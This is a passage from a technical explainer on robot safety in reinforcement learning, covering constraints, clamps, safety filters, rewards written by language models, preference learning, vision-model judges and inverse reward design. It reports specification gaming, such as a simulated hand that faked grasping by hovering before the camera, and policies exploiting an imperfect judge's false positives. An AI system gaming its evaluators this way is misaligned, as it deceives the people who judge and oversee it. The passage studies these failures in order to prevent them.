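Violations during learning hardly matter in a simulator, but they do when a robot trains on hardware. A multiplier that starts at zero doesn't penalize violations in the first attempts, which are usually the worst. Some methods use no multipliers and instead switch between raising the return and lowering whichever cost is too high. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) show in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these methods also oscillate, because the policy change that most improves the return often raises the cost, so each switch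 undoes part of the previous step. When the updates for return and cost conflict, their method removes from each the part that works against the other. This reduces the oscillation but doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within its limits while it learns.

Training also does not reward a policy for staying well inside a limit that slows it down. The hand in the example settles at exactly 100 N, so if its real contact forces are spread evenly above and below the predicted force, half of them will exceed the limit. In Kim and colleagues' tests, foot slip settled at exactly the permitted 0.2 m/s under an algorithm that disregards a limit once the policy meets it. Their own algorithm adds log(d − J_C)/t to the objective. This term falls steeply as the constrained quantity J_C nears its limit d, and slip settled at 0.15 m/s. A smaller t gives wider margins but less reward.

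Hard limits need a margin because a policy that stays within them in the training simulator may exceed them elsewhere. With a limit of 3.3 W, the robot BRUCE used 2.8 W at 0.2 m/s in its training simulator but 3.5 W in a second simulator.

Checking a limit on the real robot requires a sensor. Kim and colleagues recorded 25 minutes of Raibo walking outdoors and could check three of the eleven limits, those on joint angle, speed and torque. Joints exceeded the torque limit 0.2% of the time, or about three seconds per joint, well within the permitted 2.5%. BRUCE has no precise force sensors under its feet, so Huang and colleagues had to infer lighter footfalls from lower knee torque. Their energy limit, like an energy penalty, doesn't count the heat a motor produces while holding still.

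### Clamps, ceilings and filters outside the policy

All of these methods shape what the policy learns, but they don't stop a bad command once the robot is running, perhaps in a situation that never came up in training. Engineers therefore put limits between the policy and the motors to stop such commands regardless of what the policy has learned.

The simplest hard limit is a torque clamp, which reduces any command above a set value to that value. It protects the motor and gears well, though it must allow enough torque for tasks such as hammering. It protects whatever the hand hits much less. In the earlier collision at 1 m/s, removing the motor's push entirely would have lowered the peak force only from 442 to 400 N. A clamp can even make a collision worse because it also limits braking. Halving the available torque doubles the distance the hand needs to stop.

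A speed ceiling limits the force of impact, provided the engineer knows the effective mass and stiffness. Keeping the 4 kg hand's impact force below 100 N everywhere would require a ceiling of 0.25 m/s, and a one-metre move would take at least 4 seconds instead of 0.63. The retiming experiments found that applying a lower ceiling only near objects avoids most of this delay, but this fails if the robot doesn't detect the object.

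A safety filter checks each command against a model of the robot and replaces it if the result would be unsafe. Chane-Sane and colleagues cite work on this approach under the name "shielding". For a moving hand, the filter could permit only speeds from which the hand can still stop before the nearest obstacle:

v²/(2a) + v·h ≤ distance

where a is the braking deceleration and h is the delay before braking starts. With 10 m/s², a delay of 20 ms and an obstacle 10 cm away, the highest permitted speed is 1.23 m/s.

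The guarantee holds only if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If the motor can actually brake at only 5 m/s², a hand moving at the permitted speed hits the obstacle at 0.87 m/s, with a force of about 350 N. Gu and colleagues make the same point about methods from control theory and formal verification, which can give strong guarantees but need a model of the robot or outside knowledge of which states are safe. For example, a filter whose map includes the walls but not a wine glass won't protect the glass.

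The policy should train with its external limits in place, as the running robot Hound did with its motor limits. But if the reward depends only on speed, a policy trained with a filter learns to rely on the filter and issues commands at the edge of what it allows. Any error in the filter's model then matters at nearly every step.

With a legged robot, the filter may have no safe command to substitute. An arm can usually brake and hold still, but a robot in the flight phase of a run can't stop, and if it lands badly enough, every command available to the filter ends in a fall. The fall became unavoidable several steps earlier, when the policy set the robot's speed.

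## Rewards written by language models or learned from people

Penalties and hard limits depend on someone thinking of the right quantity and writing it down. Since 2023, engineers have used language models for part of this work, having them write the reward as program code. Others train a neural network to score the robot instead of writing a formula, using people's judgements, camera images or recordings of natural motion. These methods save a lot of work, but the resulting rewards can still leave out force, heat and breakage.

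### How a language model revises a reward

Eureka, a system from 2023, established the usual method for writing rewards with a language model. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate and rates the policies with a separate task score. It returns the best candidate to the model, along with its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and the model uses these to write new candidates. After several rounds, the system keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

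*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to real robots and includes one such revision, for a four-legged robot balancing on a yoga ball. The language model, GPT-4, first gave a weight of 1 to height, 1 to keeping the feet near the top of the ball and 0.1 to smooth commands. After receiving the training record, it raised the weight on smoothness to 0.5 and the weight on height to 2, and changed the shape of the height term. The average time on the ball during training rose from about 116 to 408 steps.

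This loop automates the trial and error by which people usually design rewards, and it uses the task score to choose which reward to keep. In the running task that Ma and colleagues used most, the score depends only on how closely the simulated robot matches a speed of 2 m/s. They point out that a policy can often raise a simulated score by overexerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. The search can therefore still select for speed alone, even if every candidate reward contains penalties.

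### A quadruped told to run at 2 m/s

To counter this, Ma and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt. With or without it, the prompt asked for a reward that would make a four-legged Unitree Go1 run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. The safety instruction said that the policy would run on a real robot and asked for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m, a level body, smooth leg movements, little change between commands, and joints kept away from their limits.

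| | With safety instruction | Without safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term (e is the speed error in m/s) | exp(−\|e\|) | exp(−e²/2) |
| Other terms | Height, tilt, joint limits, changes in command | Changes in command, body rotation |
| Speed in simulation | 1.70 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Speed on the real robot | 1.21 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the robot ran 8% faster in simulation but failed to walk in the laboratory. Choosing by task score would therefore have meant picking the wrong policy. The score per step is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the robot's speed and the 2 m/s target. This gives 0.89 for the policy trained without the instruction, which ran at 1.83 m/s, and 0.70 for the policy trained with it, which ran at 1.70 m/s.

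This is the closest published comparison to a test of a speed-only reward, but it doesn't test one, because both rewards fall when the robot exceeds 2 m/s and so neither encourages it to go as fast as possible. The reward written without the instruction also penalises jerky commands and subtracts 0.25, a quarter of the full speed reward, for every radian per second of body rotation. GPT-4 added both penalties unprompted. The comparison does show that a reward with some sensible penalties can still produce a policy that works only in the simulator.

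GPT-4 also combined the terms differently in the two rewards, adding them in the version without the instruction and multiplying them in the other. When the terms are multiplied, poor posture also shrinks the reward for speed. A torso 5 cm too low cuts the total by 22%, and a 10° lean cuts it by 58%, as much as running 0.87 m/s too slowly. In the skating humanoid's weighted sum, a 10° lean reduced the reward only as much as a speed error of 0.09 m/s. The multiplied reward is also zero for any step in which a joint leaves its permitted range. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra terms from the effect of multiplying them.

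Neither policy in the table was trained with domain randomisation. When GPT-4 also chose the ranges for friction, mass and other simulator settings, policies trained with the safety-instructed reward averaged 1.66 m/s in the real world over 16 sets of ranges, compared with 1.32 m/s for the reward and ranges that people had designed. To get useful ranges, Ma and colleagues first tested how far they could change each setting before the initial policy failed, then put those limits in the prompt.

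Without limits on the range of physics used in training, or with very wide ones, 15 of 16 policies trained with the same safety-instructed reward as before moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Safety terms in a reward can't make a robot move gently if training in an unrealistic range of physics has taught it violent corrections.

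### Safety terms that nobody requested

The safety instruction was close to a list of penalty terms in plain English, and GPT-4 turned it into code without adding a penalty for torque, which the prompt didn't mention. The same happened with a robot hand that turns a cube. The human-written reward penalised torque and mechanical work, while GPT-4's reward roughly followed the prompt and penalised drops, unusual finger positions and moving the cube out of place.

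GPT-4's version also penalised drops less. In the human-written reward, the penalty for dropping the cube equalled 32 steps of full rotation reward. In GPT-4's, it equalled about 11 steps of rotation reward for a hand turning at 0.47 rad/s, the average speed of the best policy. Over the 16 sets of randomisation ranges, the real hand turned the cube further with GPT-4's reward than with the human design (4.67 radians compared with 3.24), but it held the cube for an average of 16.3 seconds of the 20-second trial, whereas with the human design it never dropped it. With the best of the 16 sets, the hand turned the cube 9.39 radians and held it for the full 20 seconds, so the ranges must have mattered as well as the reward.

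ARCHIE, a system by Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, drops the revision loop. GPT-4 writes the reward once, along with the tests for success and failure. A fixed formula then adds a reward for success:

success reward = 10 · T · max(sum of bonuses, 1)

Here T is the maximum number of steps, 1,000, and the bonuses are the positive terms at that moment, such as a point for each finger touching the object. The success reward is at least ten times what the robot could collect by holding the object until time ran out, so the robot gains nothing by stalling.

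The formula also creates a strong incentive to hurry. In one of the ten published tasks, the robot lifts a laboratory vial by 10 cm. The bonuses at that point total about 12.1, which makes success worth 121,000 points. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, succeeding one step (a hundredth of a second) later lowers that value by about 1,200 points. A penalty of 5 for a sudden 5 N rise in force, like the one used to train a robot hand to press gently, would therefore make no difference.

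None of the ten rewards penalizes force, torque, speed or abrupt commands. Four read the contact force from the simulator but never use it. The example in the prompt does the same, so GPT-4 may have copied the line. The reward for touching the vial is the same whether the grip is gentle or crushing. The prompt also advises that penalties for unwanted actions "should be very small in absolute value". In a task with two cubes, the reward subtracts 0.01 for knocking the wrong cube 1 cm out of place and adds 6 for touching the right one with both fingers. The failure test protects the wrong cube instead, by ending the episode when that cube moves more than 5 mm.

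Letting the model write the success test is risky too. The test printed for lowering a vial into a centrifuge contains a double negative, so it counts the task as solved only if the vial is low enough and the robot has also failed, by losing contact with a finger or moving the vial more than 4 cm sideways. It would pass a robot that dropped the vial into the centrifuge and fail one that held it properly. Turcato and colleagues may have run different code. But if the same test supplies both the reward and the reported success rate, a mistake in it raises both, and only someone watching the robot would notice.

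Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, return to the loop with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system, LIMEN, writes the reward, chooses what the policy senses, and selects among 30 candidates by success rate. Its general instructions contain nothing about hardware or safety, but the model still penalised torque, jerky commands, tilt and falls for a Go1 that had to withstand pushes, and large or changing commands for a Franka Panda arm that had to follow a moving target.

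The Panda penalties are tiny. If commands run from −1 to 1, reversing all eight in one step subtracts about 0.011 from the reward, while perfect tracking adds 1. Selection can't correct this, because success means staying within 2 cm of the target on average, however roughly the arm moves. Selection also favours lucky results. The best candidates had success rates of 55% for the Go1 and 67% for the Panda during the search, but 48% and 45% when Jaswal and colleagues retrained them with ten new random seeds.

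| System | Did the prompt ask for safety? | Charges the model wrote | Tests on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrEureka, running | Yes | Height, tilt, joint limits, changes in command | 16 sets of ranges, three training runs each |
| DrEureka's comparison, running | No | Changes in command, body rotation | Failed to walk |
| ARCHIE, ten manipulation tasks | Only through task-specific failure conditions | Drops, distance and displacement, but not force or torque | Demonstrations on an ABB YuMi, without trial counts |
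| LIMEN, Go1 and Panda | No | Torque, smoothness, tilt and falls for the Go1; size and change of commands for the Panda | None reported |

The models seem to add the penalties that are common in published code for similar tasks. Smoothness terms are standard in rewards for walking, which may be why GPT-4 included one for the Go1 without being asked but not for the YuMi arm. The prompts also differed, so this is only a guess. On the real YuMi, a conventional controller followed the trajectories from the simulation and regulated the gripper's force, so the vial's safety depended partly on that controller and not only on the learned policy.

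### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred clip usually had the higher total. If the two clips total R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

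1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

A neural network can learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour. If the network's predicted reward is 2 points higher for one clip than for the other, the predicted chance that a person will prefer that clip is 88%. The policy trains on the predicted reward, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the network learns from their answers. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a good reward.

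The same work produced a well-known failure, which Krakovna and colleagues include among their examples of specification gaming. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping, and the people judging the clips approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that viewers could judge depth.

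That repair worked because the missing information could be made visible. Much of what matters on a physical robot can't be seen in a clip of a second or two. A hand hitting a table with 400 N can look much like one hitting it with 100 N, and a motor at 100 °C looks like a cold one. Someone comparing two clips may well choose the faster robot, and the network will then learn to reward speed. An engineer could display force and temperature next to the video, but would have to know beforehand that they matter.

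### Camera images as a judge

Asking people for thousands of judgements is slow, so some researchers use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge whether the robot has completed the task it was given. *RoboReward* (2026) used such a model to train a real WidowX arm, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at putting a toy monkey on a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, with each rate measured over 20 trials. Rewards from a human judge worked better, and those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, worked much worse.

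Gains this large suggest that the arm mostly learned the tasks rather than ways to get failures scored as successes. They don't show how many failed attempts the model scored as successes, which matters most early in training, when failures are common. Suppose a model correctly passes 90% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, then in 100 attempts the model rewards an average of 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failures.

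If those errors are random, training can still work, since a success is nine times as likely as a failure to earn a reward. Systematic errors are worse. If the model always passes one particular failure, such as a gripper resting in front of the toy, a policy that goes there every time earns a reward in 100% of its attempts, compared with 90% for a policy that always succeeds. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that false positives can draw a policy towards states that look successful but aren't. It proposes rewording the instruction before training until the model judges a small set of demonstrations more accurately.

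*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how a vision-language model can give the same robot motion contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a learned reward can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a poor policy, because optimisation moves the robot towards behaviour that was rare in the data.

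A judge that sees only the result can't tell whether the arm eased the drawer open or yanked it to the end of its rails, and discounting makes the yank score higher because it finishes sooner.

### Copying natural motion

For walking and running, designers can replace many of the terms for smoothness, posture and foot placement with a reward for resembling recorded motion. In *AMP* (2021), Peng, Ma and colleagues trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell short pieces of recorded motion from pieces the policy produced. It learns to output D = 1 for recorded motion and D = −1 for the policy's. The policy receives a style reward of

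max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

which is 1 when the discriminator takes the motion for a recording, 0.75 when it is undecided and 0 when it correctly identifies the policy. This is added to a task reward, such as one for following a speed command.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a real four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022). A few seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd were enough to give the robot energy-efficient gaits that changed naturally with speed, without a long list of hand-tuned reward terms.

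Animals mostly move in ways that spare their joints, so rewarding a robot for copying them discourages some harmful movements without the designer having to specify them. But the recordings contain positions and speeds, not forces, and a robot with heavier feet than a dog's will hit the ground harder with the same gait. The style reward is also capped, so a reward proportional to speed can outweigh it if the robot goes fast enough. Even with its style reward, the sprinting humanoid adopted unnatural postures at its highest speeds.

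### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods produce a score that the robot then maximises as if it were complete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a different reading in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it works there. The robot should therefore treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and as weak evidence about anything those environments didn't contain. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

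exp(β · true return of the resulting policy in the design environment)

where β measures how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

The delivery robot from earlier shows how the inference works. Its fast policy, A, is better if a broken object costs less than 82 seconds, and its careful policy, B, is better if it costs more. Suppose the robot initially considers costs of 0, 80 and 1,000 seconds equally likely, and the designer writes a speed-only reward. The designer's alternative was a reward that also charged the true cost of breakage and would have led to policy B in a room full of glasses. With β = 0.1 per second, the robot's conclusion depends on the room the designer had in mind:

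| Cost of a broken object | Reward written for unbreakable cups | Reward written for glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 33% | 54% |
| 80 s | 33% | 45% |
| 1,000 s | 33% | 1% |
| Average cost | 360 s | 46 s |

With unbreakable cups, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer from the designer's choice how much breakage matters. If it later encounters a glass, it should still consider all three penalties for breakage possible and use the careful policy. If the designer wrote the speed-only reward for a room full of glasses, the robot should conclude that breakage probably doesn't matter much and use the fast policy.

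That second inference is badly wrong if the designer forgot about breakage. The method assumes that people choose rewards reasonably well for the environments they consider, but many of Booth and colleagues' participants did not, even for a very simple task. The robot also needs a way to represent breakage as a possible harm. If it treats everything unfamiliar as potentially harmful, it may refuse to do useful work in an ordinary kitchen.

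Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the same reasoning to make the designer's job easier in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program infers one common reward that explains them all. For the delivery robot, the designer could write one formula for plastic cups, another for glasses and a third for a corridor with people in it. In user studies with a grid world and a seven-joint arm, people worked faster and produced better rewards this way than when they wrote one formula for every environment at once. The advantage was greatest when the problem split into simpler parts.

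Neither method helps with a situation the designer never thinks of. Assisted reward design, a method from He and Dragan, can reveal such situations. The program keeps a range of plausible true rewards and proposes environments that would help tell them apart. For the delivery robot, a room with one wine glass would be a good choice, because breakage penalties of 0 and 1,000 seconds lead to different policies there. A room of plastic cups would be a poor choice, because both penalties lead to the same policy. The designer sees the robot hurry and break the wine glass in simulation, then adds the missing term to the reward.

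This works only if the simulator can model a glass breaking. If it treats every object as rigid, the glass would survive any impact, and the designer would see a fast, successful delivery.
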